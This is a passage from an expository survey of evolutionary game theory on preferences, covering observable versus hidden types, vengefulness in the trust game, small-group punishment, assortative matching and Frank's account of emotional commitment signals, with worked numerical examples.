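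The change reverses the result because residents can see the handshake too, and they may hate whoever offers it. Herold and Kuzmics construct a "fully discriminating" type that plays some chosen strategy with its own kind and tries to minimize everyone else's material payoff. They prove that this type can sustain any symmetric outcome that pays more than the minmax payoff, which is the most a player can guarantee herself however hostile her opponent is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the minmax payoff is 1, because a player can guarantee herself at least 1 by defecting and her opponent can hold her to 1 by also defecting.

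Suppose the residents cooperate with each other exactly half the time, which earns them an average of 2.625. To sustain this, Herold and Kuzmics assume that each resident wants to do the opposite of what a fellow resident does, which makes the even mix the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. Residents defect against anyone else. If entrants of some other type make up a tenth of the population and always cooperate with each other, they earn at most 1.35 overall, while the residents earn at least 2.46. The handshake still lets entrants cooperate with each other, but they meet residents nine times as often as they meet each other.

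The residents could have settled on almost any outcome. If they cooperated with each other only a tenth of the time, they would earn 1.305, barely more than materialists do, and would be just as hard to displace at a small enough rate of entry. Herold and Kuzmics conclude that the indirect evolutionary approach has "almost no predictive power" about outcomes above the minmax payoff when preferences are observable, and suggest that separate societies might therefore play the same game in very different ways.

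The proof uses a demanding standard called strong stability. The residents must all be of one type and have only one equilibrium among themselves. After any small mixture of entrants arrives, play must stay close to what it was, and the residents must earn strictly more than every entrant in every equilibrium. Adding more types cannot upset the result, because the residents hold down any outsider's payoff, whatever the outsider wants. The residents do not always need detailed information. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they only have to recognize that a stranger is not one of them.

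Types that do not discriminate can never meet this standard. For any such type, there could be another that behaves identically toward everyone now present but would treat some absent type differently. This other type would earn the same as the residents, so the residents would not earn strictly more.

Herold and Kuzmics show how neutral drift can turn this into a real weakness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cautious cooperators could gradually be replaced by doubles that would cooperate with some type that does not yet exist, even if it defected. The replacement would not change anyone's behavior. If that type then appears and defects, it earns 5 from each double, while the doubles earn 4.5 from each other. Drift can also cause the same problem in a simpler way. Players with a weight of 0.11 earn as much as the stable type with 0.10, and once some have accumulated, partial defectors can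 exploit them.

The vengeful Self of the trust game is also a non-discriminating type. She punishes whoever defects, whatever his preferences. Fully discriminating residents harm outsiders who have done nothing to them, which is not revenge. The theorem therefore shows that visible hostility can be very stable, but this hostility is closer to prejudice than to revenge, and it protects wasteful customs as well as good ones. Herold and Kuzmics note that hostility toward outsiders is an unfortunate but common human trait. They argue that any model of preference evolution should include types with this trait or explain why they could not arise in nature.

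### Fixed actions and the cost of complexity

A model that allows every utility function still excludes players who don't maximize one, such as someone who always fishes the same amount whatever her neighbor is like. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that once such players can enter the externality game, no strategy is evolutionarily stable. Materialists can enter a population that always plays the materialist action and earn the same as the residents. Players who always choose the action that spiteful residents choose among themselves can likewise enter the spiteful population and earn the same. Both resident populations can persist, but selection does not remove these newcomers.

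Penalties for mental effort break the tie, in favor of the fixed action in a single game but sometimes in favor of a single weight across several games. DiGiovanni and colleagues explored the second case by simulating ten players over thirty rounds in two externality games. In most rounds each player switched to the best response to a randomly chosen opponent. With k set to 1, the penalty was 0.00001 for working out best responses and up to 0.002 for each number a player had to store. When the games had m = 0.5 and m = −0.5 and were equally common, a penalty of 0.0015 per number was enough for the population to settle on one altruistic weight. When 70 percent of the games had the negative m, the weight was almost zero. When 90 percent did, it was spiteful, and total payoffs were close to the lowest in the simulations. The strength of a game's effect mattered more than how common the game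 was. With m = −0.75 in one game and 0.05 in the other, the first needed to make up only about a tenth of play for spite to reach nearly its full strength.

The penalties that produce these results are small next to the payoffs, since materialists earn 0.16 in one of the two equally common games and 0.44 in the other. But the penalty for storing a number had to be at least a hundred times the penalty for working out a best response, and DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this ratio may look unrealistic. They answer that the penalty for learning and recognizing a separate rule recurs with every situation, while the penalty for a general way of deciding is fixed. The simulations make this plausible, but they don't measure either penalty in a real organism.

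A fitness penalty for complexity also weakens the secret handshake. An entrant who copies each resident but behaves differently with her own kind needs a more complex strategy than someone with a fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, handshakers at a share of 1 percent have an advantage of 0.035, so an extra penalty of 0.04 would make them die out. Any positive penalty exceeds the advantage of a sufficiently small group. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, with such penalties, the handshake cannot displace players who always choose the materialist action in a single game, even though the outcome is inefficient. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the same holds for altruistic or spiteful weights across several games.

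The same reasoning would shorten Herold and Kuzmics' long list of stable outcomes. Residents who cooperate a tenth of the time gain only 0.305 over players who always defect, who don't need to recognize anyone. If telling residents from outsiders lowered payoffs by more than that, the defectors would take over. Customs that give their members high payoffs could survive the reduction.

A mistaken theory of how games work is another simple way to commit oneself, besides a utility function that stays the same from game to game. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, He and Libgober (2020) let types differ in their beliefs about how the game works and learn within the limits of those beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks that results depend only on her own action can fit this theory to her experience and end up with the commitment that gives her the highest payoff in each game.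 In some environments, mistaken beliefs that adjust in this way can invade a population of correctly informed materialists when no single fixed belief could.

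## Theorems and models in which preferences are hidden

A vengeful Self does well in the trust game because Other can see that she is vengeful and so cooperates. When preferences are hidden, Other knows only what share of Selves are vengeful.

### The collapse of hidden vengefulness

In the trust game of Friedman and Singh (2009) with c = 0.5 and v = 2, a vengeful Self loses 2 to inflict a harm of v/c = 4 on an Other who defects. If a share x of Selves are vengeful, an Other expects 2 − 4x from defecting and 1 from cooperating, so he cooperates whenever x is greater than c/v = 0.25.

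Above that threshold, every Self trusts and gets the same cooperation, whatever her type. The types differ only in how they respond to a tremble, when an Other defects by accident. If this happens one time in twenty, an avenger's average payoff is 0.80 and a materialist's is 0.90. Under the replicator dynamics, x changes at the rate −0.1x(1 − x), so a population that starts 90 percent vengeful reaches the threshold after about 33 generations. Friedman and Singh (2003), in *Negative Reciprocity*, call this an intrinsic free-rider problem.

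The vengeful share does not recover once it drops below 0.25. If all Selves opt out, nobody gains from being vengeful. In another equilibrium, avengers keep trusting because the pleasure of revenge makes a defection less painful to them. Some materialists also trust, and Others cooperate half the time. Ignoring trembles, avengers earn −1 on average and materialists earn 0, so the avengers die out faster than before.

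Without trembles, both types earn 1 when the vengeful share is above the threshold, so their shares can drift. Herold (2010), in *Carrot or Stick*, points out that this drift works against cooperation in the long run, because nothing pushes the vengeful share back up after a small fall, and selection drives it to zero once it is below the threshold. He adds that random mutation toward equal shares might keep the population above a low threshold. With trembles one time in twenty, this would require nearly 4 percent of Selves to switch type at random in each generation, which seems high for an inherited trait.

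### What the theorems rule out

The same weakness affects any hidden preference that changes what its holder does. Others cannot respond to a preference they cannot see, so it affects its holder's payoff only through the holder's own actions. A materialist with correct beliefs already chooses the action with the highest material payoff, and anyone who chooses a worse one earns less.

In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya (1997) prove a general version of this for randomly matched players. When selection acts on the fitness that people's choices earn them, the population's overall pattern of play must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which everyone wants only material payoff. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reach the same conclusion in Proposition 5, for the version of their model in which players never observe each other's preferences. They also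 find that residents can sustain any strict Nash equilibrium, even an inefficient one such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

This alone does not exclude the Nash equilibrium of the trust game in which Self's plan to punish keeps Other cooperating. Excluding it requires Ely and Yilankaya's second result, that weak additional assumptions about evolution imply a perfect equilibrium, which must survive small mistakes. The plan to punish does not survive them, because if Other defects by mistake, Self does better by forgiving.

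Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, show that when preferences are hidden, materialism is locally stable in essentially any standard environment, meaning it recovers from small disturbances. It is also globally stable in a large set of environments. Both results require society to divide into many subgroups.

Other types can survive alongside materialists if they behave the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a materialist, a spiteful player and someone who likes defecting all defect, so they earn the same and can coexist. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, note that if the model allows enough types, no type strictly outperforms all the others, because some mutant will always act just as the residents do. Hidden vengefulness can therefore persist where every Self opts out. But if Selves trust by accident one time in twenty and Others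 defect, avengers lose an extra 0.1 per encounter and die out.

These results also assume that players have correct beliefs about how others behave. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, relaxes this assumption in a game where two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Selfish players who expect their partners to stop do so themselves at the first opportunity, so they never learn how many partners would have continued. Altruists who maximize the pair's total payoff always continue. With Gamba's payoffs, altruists earn more than selfish players once they make up over a quarter of the population, even though nobody can see who they are.

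A similar error could sustain trust. If Others wrongly believed that most Selves would retaliate, they would cooperate and never discover their mistake. But materialist Selves would benefit from this belief as much as avengers would, so it would sustain cooperation without giving vengefulness an advantage.

### Seeing a partner's type some of the time

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also consider intermediate cases, in which each player sees the partner's preferences with probability p, independently of what the partner sees. A player who doesn't see them knows only each type's share of the population. The results for p = 0 and p = 1 still hold near those values. Outcomes that are not Nash equilibria are unstable when p is close to 0, and inefficient outcomes are unstable when p is close to 1.

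Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is unstable whenever p, the probability that a player sees her partner's type, is below 1. When p is 1, only one type can sustain cooperation, and it cooperates only with a partner who is sure to cooperate. Suppose that the residents are of this type, p is 0.99 and a few entrants arrive who always defect. A resident who cannot see her partner's type is no longer sure that he will cooperate, so she defects. A resident who recognizes another resident knows that he defects whenever he fails to recognize her, so she defects too. More tolerant residents would keep cooperating, but partial defectors could exploit them.

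Partial observability can also upset an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose two players get 6 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If their choices differ, the one who chose B gets 5 and the other gets 0. The residents all choose B. Entrants choose A when they recognize another entrant and B otherwise, so they earn 2 against residents, just as residents do. Their payoffs against each other are:

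| Which entrants recognize their partner | Probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both | p² | 6 |
| Only one | 2p(1 − p) | 2.5 |
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 2 |

This comes to 2 + p + 3p², which is more than 2 for any p above 0, so even rare recognition upsets the equilibrium. If the payoff of 5 were 3 instead, the entrants would earn 2 − p + 5p² against each other and would gain only if p exceeded 0.2.

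In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 4.5, 0, 5 and 1, entrants who cooperate only with partners they recognize as entrants earn 1 + 3p + 0.5p² against each other, so mutual defection is also unstable for any p above 0. Between the two extremes, a population cannot settle permanently on either universal cooperation or universal defection.

Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that how informative signals about a partner's preferences are matters more here than how often they arrive. If the signals are almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however frequent they are. The entrants above never mistake a resident for an entrant. Suppose instead that they always recognize each other but also mistake some residents for entrants, and lose 2 each time by choosing A. When entrants make up 1 percent of the population, they gain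 overall only if they mistake fewer than about one resident in fifty. People's faces and manner are probably signals of this kind, always visible but easy to misread.

Once vengefulness is common in the trust game, it can persist with much less observability. Suppose more than a quarter of Selves have v = 2 and the rest are materialists. Other cooperates with Selves he cannot read, but defects against those he can see are materialists. If trembles occur one time in twenty, materialists average 0.90 − 1.9p, where p is the probability that Other recognizes a Self's type, and avengers still average 0.80. Avengers therefore do better if p is above about 0.053, or one in nineteen. Recognition this rare is enough to offset the payoff avengers lose by punishing trembles, but not to explain how they became common.

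### Punishing in small groups

Ok and Vega-Redondo's result requires many subgroups. In a small population, by contrast, an avenger can gain by making her rivals poorer. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, study a simplified ultimatum game in which a proposer with 2 units offers either half or a small amount ε and keeps the rest. Everyone plays everyone else once in each role. Players don't know a partner's type, but they know how many members of the group are vengeful and would reject ε.

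Suppose all proposers make the low offer. In a group of N people, a vengeful responder gives up ε in each of N − 1 encounters. But as a proposer she faces one rejecter fewer than a materialist does, because she never plays against herself, and this gains her 2 − ε. She comes out ahead if

2 − ε > ε(N − 1), or N < 2/ε.

With ε at 0.1, vengefulness spreads in groups of up to 19. It stops spreading when roughly half the group is vengeful, because low offers are no longer profitable and everyone offers half. Trembles then help the avengers instead of hurting them, because each accidental low offer gives them the same relative advantage on a smaller scale.

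In this calculation, hidden avengers gain only if N − 1 is smaller than the ratio of the harm a punisher does to what she loses by punishing. The ratio is 19 in Huck and Oechssler's game when ε is 0.1. In the trust game with c = 0.5 it is only 2, so even if everyone played both roles, hidden avengers would gain this way only in a group of two. The mechanism favors punishment that hurts the target far more than the punisher, which is rare in fights between people of similar strength.

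Huck and Oechssler extend the result to large populations by dividing them into groups that split when they reach a maximum size. If that size is below 2/ε and mutations are very rare, nearly all offers are fair in the long run, wherever the population starts. In larger groups, either fairness or materialism can persist. The result also requires proposers to respond to the makeup of their group. Huck and Oechssler find that if people inherited fixed strategies instead, low offers would almost always prevail. People who made fair offers but accepted any offer could accumulate by drift, and people who made low offers could then exploit them.

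### Groups that break up and re-form

Avengers can also gain from the cooperation their presence brings about in their own group. Herold divides a large population at random into groups, lets people interact within them, and then remixes everyone. This is called a haystack model, after mice that breed in separate haystacks until the harvest scatters them. Types are hidden, but Others adjust their behavior to the number of avengers in their group.

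Herold's punishment game resembles the trust game without the chance to opt out. With the numbers used above, Self gets 1 if Other cooperates, −1 if he defects and −3 if she then takes revenge. Others cooperate if more than a quarter of the Selves in their group are vengeful, which means at least two in a group with six Selves.

An avenger's payoff compared with a materialist's depends on the other five Selves. If none of them is vengeful, she punishes in vain and loses 2. If exactly one is, she tips the group into cooperation and gains 2. If there are more, she makes no difference. When avengers make up a share q of the whole population, she therefore breaks even if the first two cases are equally likely:

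5q(1 − q)⁴ = (1 − q)⁵, so q = 1/6.

Avengers take over if their share starts above one sixth and vanish if it starts below. Herold proves that this pattern is general unless a single avenger is enough to make a group's Others cooperate. In groups of three Selves, one is enough, so avengers spread however rare they are. In groups of ten, the threshold rises to a quarter.

Herold also shows that his results change little if trembles are rare enough, but the trembles in the earlier examples are frequent enough to matter. When nearly everyone is vengeful, an avenger seldom changes how her group behaves, yet she still gives up payoff to punish accidents. With six Selves per group, the vengeful share settles at about 63 percent if trembles occur one time in twenty, and at about 77 percent if they occur one time in a hundred.

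Avengers still struggle to enter a population of materialists, because the first few nearly always punish in vain. Friedman and Singh (2004), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, call this the threshold problem and argue that interactions in small groups can overcome it. Herold's solution relies on people who reward cooperation. These rewarders can invade when rare because they lose by rewarding only in groups where their rewards have already produced cooperation. As cooperation spreads, they reward more often and lose more, so they end up coexisting with materialists. But they make cooperative groups more common, and avengers have little to punish in such groups. If a reward of 4 influenced Others as strongly as a harm of 4, avengers could enter the six-Self groups once rewarders exceeded one sixth of the population. They would then displace both rewarders and materialists.

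In this model, vengefulness can survive even when players cannot tell which members of their group are vengeful, as long as they can learn how vengeful the group is overall. They do not have to know the group's makeup at the start, since Herold gets nearly the same results when players simply repeat whichever action has satisfied them most on average. Groups must last long enough for players to learn this way, and preferences must change slowly compared with how often the groups are remixed.

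### Assortative matching and partner choice

Random matching is another assumption behind the negative theorems. Matching is assortative when people meet their own type more often than chance would produce, for example because they deal with relatives or neighbors who acquired the same values. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index σ, which for a rare mutant is the probability of meeting another mutant like herself. They show that with hidden types, selection favors people who maximize

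(1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x),

where π(x, y) is the material payoff from doing x when the partner does y. The second term is what a person would earn if her partner acted as she does, so Alger and Weibull describe σ as her degree of morality. On the fishing lake, with σ at one half, the stable type fishes less than a materialist, with an effort of 3.64, because a greedier mutant would often share the lake with someone equally greedy. It earns 16.53 instead of 16.

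Vengeance gains less from this than kindness does. In a trust-game population where materialists fill both roles, Selves opt out. Rare entrants who trust as Selves and cooperate as Others can spread if σ exceeds one third. Entrants who are vengeful as Selves and materialist as Others also cooperate among themselves, out of fear of revenge, but they lose payoff by taking revenge whenever they trust a resident. With v = 2, they can spread only if σ exceeds 0.6. Alger and Weibull note that moral types may also reject positive offers in ultimatum games, so a refusal that looks vengeful need not come from a taste for revenge.

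When people choose their partners, assortative matching can arise without any outside cause. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* compares two types of people who do well when types are visible. The first type puts efficient play first and their own gain second. They can fall behind when types are hidden, because someone who proposes a new partnership cannot be sure that the person who accepts shares her aims. The second, called parochial efficient types, value only matches with their own type and try to maximize the pair's total payoff. Since they place no value on matches with outsiders, the risk of meeting one does not deter them from leaving a bad partner. They end up with each other, play efficiently and earn at least as much as any rival type.

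These people are loyal to their group without being vengeful. They abandon outsiders and have no reason to sacrifice anything to harm them. If people lose little by leaving, they can escape a cheat without punishing him, so partner choice probably reduces the advantage of a taste for revenge.

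## A model of vengefulness that others see imperfectly

Vengefulness pays when others can see it and dies out when they cannot, but real people can judge a stranger's temper and sometimes get it wrong. In *Equilibrium vengeance*, Friedman and Singh add such errors to the trust game and ask whether vengefulness can last in a large population where people meet at random.

Each Self is either a materialist or an avenger. Before acting, Other gets an impression of which type she is, and this impression is wrong with probability a for either type. Both players also tremble with probability e. In the paper's main example, a = 0.1, e = 0.05, c = 0.5 and v = 2, so an avenger responds to defection by inflicting a harm of 4 and losing 2 herself.

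A 2006 draft by Friedman and Singh explains why two types are enough. If Others saw Self's vengefulness, v, perfectly, Self's payoff would jump at v = c and then decline slowly because of trembles. Errors in perception smooth out the jump, leaving one peak at v = 0 and another somewhat above c, with a dip between them. If temperaments change in small steps toward higher payoffs, everyone ends up near one peak or the other.

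The draft also points out that Other needs a direct impression of Self's type. Self's decision to trust Other is not enough, because a materialist can make the same decision.

### What Others infer from a fallible impression

As when types are hidden, Other should cooperate if he thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that Self is vengeful. His estimate now depends on his impression of Self, as well as on the share x of Selves who are vengeful and which Selves choose to trust.

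Friedman and Singh find seven families of equilibria for a given v and x. In three of them, everyone follows a definite rule, apart from trembles:

| Equilibrium | What players intend | Vengeful share x | Avenger earns | Materialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad pooling | All Selves opt out, and Others would defect | Up to 0.036 | −0.140 | −0.045 |
| Separating | Only avengers trust, and Others cooperate only with Selves who look vengeful | 0.002 to 0.136 | 0.418 | −0.036 |
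| Good pooling | All Selves trust, and all Others cooperate | 0.75 and above | 0.760 | 0.855 |

We can find the limits on x by counting. In an example of good pooling with 1,000 Selves, 750 are avengers. Others mistake 75 of the avengers for materialists and correctly identify 225 of the 250 materialists. Exactly a quarter of the 300 Selves who look harmless are avengers, so Other is barely willing to cooperate with them. If avengers were any rarer, Other would do better to defect against anyone who looked harmless.

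Bad pooling breaks down at a much lower share of avengers, about 3.6%. If 36 of 1,000 Selves are avengers, about 32 of them look vengeful, and so do 96 of the materialists. A Self who looks vengeful then has a one-in-four chance of being an avenger, and above that chance Others start cooperating with such Selves. Without these impressions, Others would start cooperating only once avengers made up more than a quarter of the population, so even fallible impressions reduce the critical share by a factor of about seven.

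In the separating equilibrium, Others can also learn from a Self's decision to trust, because only avengers intend to trust and the few materialists who do so trust by mistake. With 136 avengers among 1,000 Selves, about 13 avengers and 39 materialists end up trusting while looking harmless. If the share of avengers were any higher, Others would no longer risk defecting against a harmless-looking Self who trusts them. When the share is between 0.002 and 0.036, either this equilibrium or bad pooling can occur, depending on what people expect of each other.

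### Why none of these equilibria lasts

In the separating equilibrium, Other defects 14 percent of the time when an avenger trusts him, either because he misreads her or by accident. She averages 0.86 × 1 − 0.14 × 3 = 0.44 when she trusts, and 0.418 overall, because she opts out by accident one time in twenty. A materialist trusts only by accident, and Other usually defects when she does, so she averages −0.036. Avengers therefore become more common until their share passes 0.136 and the separating equilibrium disappears.

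Above that point, some materialists begin to trust and some Others cooperate even with Selves who look harmless. The materialists only break even, so the vengeful share keeps growing until it reaches 0.75.

When everyone trusts and every Other cooperates, avengers earn 0.760 and materialists earn 0.855, because only avengers lose payoff by punishing trembles (accidental defections). The share of avengers therefore falls, and once it is below 0.75, Others again have a reason to act on their impressions of who is vengeful. Avengers also earn less than materialists under bad pooling, so their share shrinks toward zero.

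Selection thus pushes the share toward 0.75 from both sides. At 0.75, an Other who thinks Self looks harmless does equally well by cooperating or defecting. Some Others can therefore defect when Self looks harmless, while the rest cooperate with everyone. These defections lower materialists' payoffs much more than avengers', because materialists usually look harmless. If about 8 percent of Others defect in this way, both types of Self earn 0.73, and the share stays at 0.75.

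### The long-run equilibrium

Friedman and Singh turn this into a general definition called an evolutionary perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In the short run, the types and their shares are fixed, and players update their beliefs correctly and do the best they can. In the long run, all surviving types in a population must also earn the same material payoff, and no other type the model allows could earn more. This resembles long-run competition between firms, in which less profitable firms leave or change until those that remain earn equal profits.

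The second condition means that v has to be right as well as x. An avenger who becomes more vengeful is easier to recognize, so more Others cooperate with her, but she also pays more whenever someone defects. Friedman and Singh call these the perception effect and the cost effect. They assume that Others misread an avenger with probability

A(v) = 0.5 exp(−kv²),

where k measures how sharp perception is. When v is close to zero, Others can only guess which type they face, and they make fewer mistakes as v rises. They mistake materialists for avengers equally often.

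Let q be the share of Others who heed their impressions. An Other defects against an avenger with probability

D = e + q(1 − 2e)A(v),

where the first term comes from trembles and the second from misreading. Each defection leaves her with −1 − v instead of 1, a difference of 2 + v. Her payoff is therefore

(1 − e)[1 − (2 + v)D].

Raising v slightly lowers her payoff by D per unit of v, because she loses more each time someone defects. It also raises her payoff by 2 + v for each defection it prevents. Her best v is where the loss and the gain are equal. When k = 0.1, this is at v = 4.5, where Others defect against her about 6 percent of the time. A slight increase in v then loses her 0.060 per unit. It also prevents about 0.0093 defections per unit, and since she would lose 6.5 from each, she gains 0.060.

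Combining this condition with equal payoffs for avengers and materialists gives an equation for the equilibrium level of vengefulness:

kv³ + 2kv² + 2 = 2 exp(kv²).

The equation has one positive solution for each k. In the main example, Others misread a Self with v = 2 a tenth of the time, which corresponds to k = 0.40. The solution for that k is v = 1.66, so the avengers in the example are slightly too vengeful to last.

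Friedman and Singh's central result is that exactly two long-run equilibria exist when c is between 0 and 1, k is below about 0.61 and the tremble rate is low enough. In one, avengers and materialists coexist, all of them trust, and most Others cooperate. In the other, there are no avengers and no trust. This second equilibrium exists however well Others perceive vengefulness, because revenge just adds to Selves' losses when they trust only by accident.

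### Sharper perception and milder avengers

The formulas give the following trusting equilibria when c = 0.5 and e = 0.05:

| Sharpness of perception k | Avengers' v | Chance of misreading | Vengeful share | Each Self earns | Each Other earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.50 | 7% | 64% | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 11% | 65% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 19% | 71% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

When Others perceive vengefulness imprecisely, a Self has to be very vengeful to be told apart from the materialists. More precise perception lets avengers be milder, which leaves everyone better off because milder revenge harms both sides less. Surprisingly, Others also misread Selves more often when their perception is more precise, because avengers become so much milder that they are harder to tell from materialists.

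The level of vengefulness does not depend on the tremble rate or on the payoff lost by punishing. More trembles increase the payoff lost to revenge, but they also raise the share of Others who heed their impressions, which restores the balance. This adjustment fails if e exceeds about 0.13 when k is 0.1, or about 0.23 when k is 0.5, because so many Others would have to heed their impressions that materialists would stop trusting.

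The number of avengers rises with c, the payoff an avenger gives up to punish. With k at 0.1, their share is 45 percent when c is 0.25 and 74 percent when c is 0.75. Each avenger inflicts less harm when c is higher, so it takes more of them to keep Others cooperating.

The shape of the perception function matters more than these numbers. Friedman and Singh show that other functions, including a simple exponential, can also sustain trust, but that 1/(2 + kv) cannot, because errors become rarer too slowly as v rises. When k is 1 or less, a less vengeful player always gains more by taking milder revenge than she loses by being harder to recognize.

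The proof also has a gap, because it rules out gains to avengers from small changes in v but not from large ones. If k is 0.1 and the function applies to every individual, a lone Self with v = 0.6 would earn about 0.64, more than the 0.58 everyone else earns. She would earn more because Others would take her for an avenger about half the time. That is odd, since she is almost a materialist and Others take materialists for avengers only 7 percent of the time. In the 2006 draft, Other sees v plus a random error, so a mild Self would usually look mild, and her payoff would fall in the dip between the two peaks. The trusting equilibrium may well survive under that more natural assumption, but the 2009 proof does not show that it does.

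### Whether the population would settle there

Friedman and Singh leave open whether a population that strays from the trusting equilibrium would return to it. One reason to expect cycles is that if avengers become too common, Others do better by cooperating with everyone and ignoring their impressions. Materialists then earn more and spread, until avengers are so rare that Others do better by heeding their impressions again. Avengers recover, and the cycle repeats.

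In computer simulations, the shares followed the replicator dynamics while v moved gradually toward higher payoffs. When the population started near the trusting equilibrium, its average over time seemed to approach that equilibrium. This is weaker evidence than convergence of the population itself would be, because an average can settle even if the population keeps circling.

*How Moral Codes Evolve in a Trust Game* (2015) addresses the question with a related model in which Selves cannot display their tempers. Selves who follow a moral code instead exchange gossip about which Others defect and share the burden of punishing them. If the gossip is wrong one time in twenty, with v = 1 and c = 0.5, the model has an equilibrium in which 94.5 percent of Others cooperate and 51.3 percent of Selves follow the code.

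Under the replicator dynamics, a population near this equilibrium slowly spirals away from it. If people instead tend to choose the strategy with the highest current payoff, with some random error, the population spirals inward and settles near the equilibrium, with 89 percent of Others cooperating. The equilibrium without trust is stable under both rules, but when gossip is reliable, only populations with very few code followers reach it.

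So the same mix of behavior can be stable or unstable, depending on how people adjust. Trust has better prospects if people learn by weighing their options than if types grow in proportion to their success. But the model relies on information about what Others have done, so it does not show that the equilibrium based on visible tempers is stable.

### How vengefulness could start from zero

The equilibrium without trust is harder to escape than the low critical share of avengers suggests. In the main example, a share of 0.036 is enough, but only if those avengers already have v = 2. The threshold problem is that vengefulness, if it develops gradually, must first pass through levels below c, where revenge lowers a Self's payoff but deters nobody.

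In *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, Friedman and Singh propose that vengefulness began among people who dealt with each other repeatedly. Suppose Self and Other expect to exchange roles from time to time, and that he expects her to repay his present choice in kind from then on. Let δ measure how much a future favor is worth to him today, allowing for the delay and the chance that it never comes. If he cooperates, he gets 1 now and expects further gains worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − δ). If he defects, he gets 2 − v/c now and nothing later. He therefore cooperates if

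δ > (c − v)/(2c − v).

When Self is a materialist, Others cooperate only if δ is above one half. Any increase in v lowers this threshold, even if v is still below c, so Others who were almost patient enough to cooperate now do so.

To see how this removes the dip, suppose that c = 0.5, that Others' values of δ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that Self trusts everyone. Counting only the first encounter and ignoring trembles, she does as follows:

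| Self's v | δ above which Other cooperates | Share of Others who cooperate | Self's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 56% | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 83% | 0.60 |

Each step benefits Self, so vengefulness can grow gradually until it passes the threshold of 0.5 and also deters Others who never expect to see Self again. The authors acknowledge that the result depends on how δ varies within the group. The mechanism works only if many people are undecided. If everyone's δ is already above one half, Others cooperate with a materialist too, and vengefulness only adds losses from punishing accidents. If everyone's δ is close to zero, small increases in v deter nobody.

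Small groups also make punishment less burdensome. Instead of retaliating herself, a victim can tell the rest of the group, who then interact with others instead of the offender and lose little by doing so. This lowers c and therefore the threshold that v must pass.

In both cases, Others must know how vengeful Self is. This is plausible in a small group, because people who live together and make occasional mistakes soon find out how each of them reacts to being wronged.

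### From the group to the outside world

Strangers lack this knowledge, and Friedman and Singh suggest that strangers judge Self by her group instead. *Negative Reciprocity* gives the example of a stranger on a train in India who asks one author for his family village and surname. The answers would place the author in a group with a known reputation and would be harder to fake than personal details.

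A group's reputation for vengefulness benefits every member, but each would rather leave the revenge to others because taking it lowers her own payoff. Friedman and Singh argue that groups counter this by lowering the status of members who fall short of a norm, which affects whom they can marry and where they can live or fish. In their model, a member who falls short of the norm for vengefulness by d loses d²/(2t) in status, where t measures the group's tolerance. Becoming slightly more vengeful lowers her payoff by 1 per unit through extra punishment, but reduces her status loss by d/t per unit. These effects balance when d = t, so she falls short of the norm by exactly t. A group with a tolerance of 1 that wants its members to have a v of 2 must therefore set its norm at a v of 3.

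Friedman and Singh argue that vengefulness can persist without repeated dealings once it has passed the threshold, but that vengefulness toward outsiders would decline without group norms. A visible temper explains less in their account than in the 2009 model, because outsiders need to recognize only which group Self belongs to, and her own group keeps its reputation accurate.

### Who gains from better perception

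The 2009 model treats the sharpness of perception as fixed, although selection should act on it too. When k is 0.1, Others earn 0.72 on average, but a lone Other who never misread anyone would earn about 1.03, because he could defect against every materialist and cooperate with every avenger. If such Others spread, perception would improve throughout the population and avengers would become milder. Once k passed about 0.61, the equation's solution would no longer be a peak, and the model's balance between the benefit of being recognized and the losses from taking revenge would no longer hold.

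Materialist Selves have the opposite incentive, to pass for avengers, because they would then get the same cooperation without the losses that come from taking revenge. Friedman and Singh leave open how this contest between perception and mimicry would end in a large population without groups.

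## Models of emotional signals, mimics and deception

Frank argued in 1987 that people cannot easily pass for types they are not, because the feelings that drive them to keep promises and carry out threats also show in the face and voice. He made the argument at greater length in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*.

### Feelings that bind and show

Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that the commitment devices in Frank's theory include guilt and anger. Guilt stops people from cheating when rational self-interest favors it, and anger makes them punish a cheat when rational self-interest favors letting the matter drop.

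A feeling can make a promise or threat credible only if others can see it. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells Schelling's story of a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears she will testify. She promises not to, but he doesn't believe her because she would have no reason to keep her word once free. If he could see that she would suffer badly from guilt if she broke it, he might let her go. Similarly, a visible temper would make a threat more believable.

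Frank's formal model is about honesty. Friedman and Singh point out that he modelled a visible altruistic trait and discussed visible vengefulness only informally. In the model, people pair up for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which honest people cooperate and cheats defect. Each person gives off signals, such as posture or tone of voice, that differ on average between the two types but overlap.

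In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines that every cheat has a letter D on his forehead. Cheats could then deal only with each other and would die out. Now suppose the signals overlap, so that impressions are wrong one time in ten. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, two cooperators get 4.5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose an honest person can also insist on a guarded deal that gives both sides 1.

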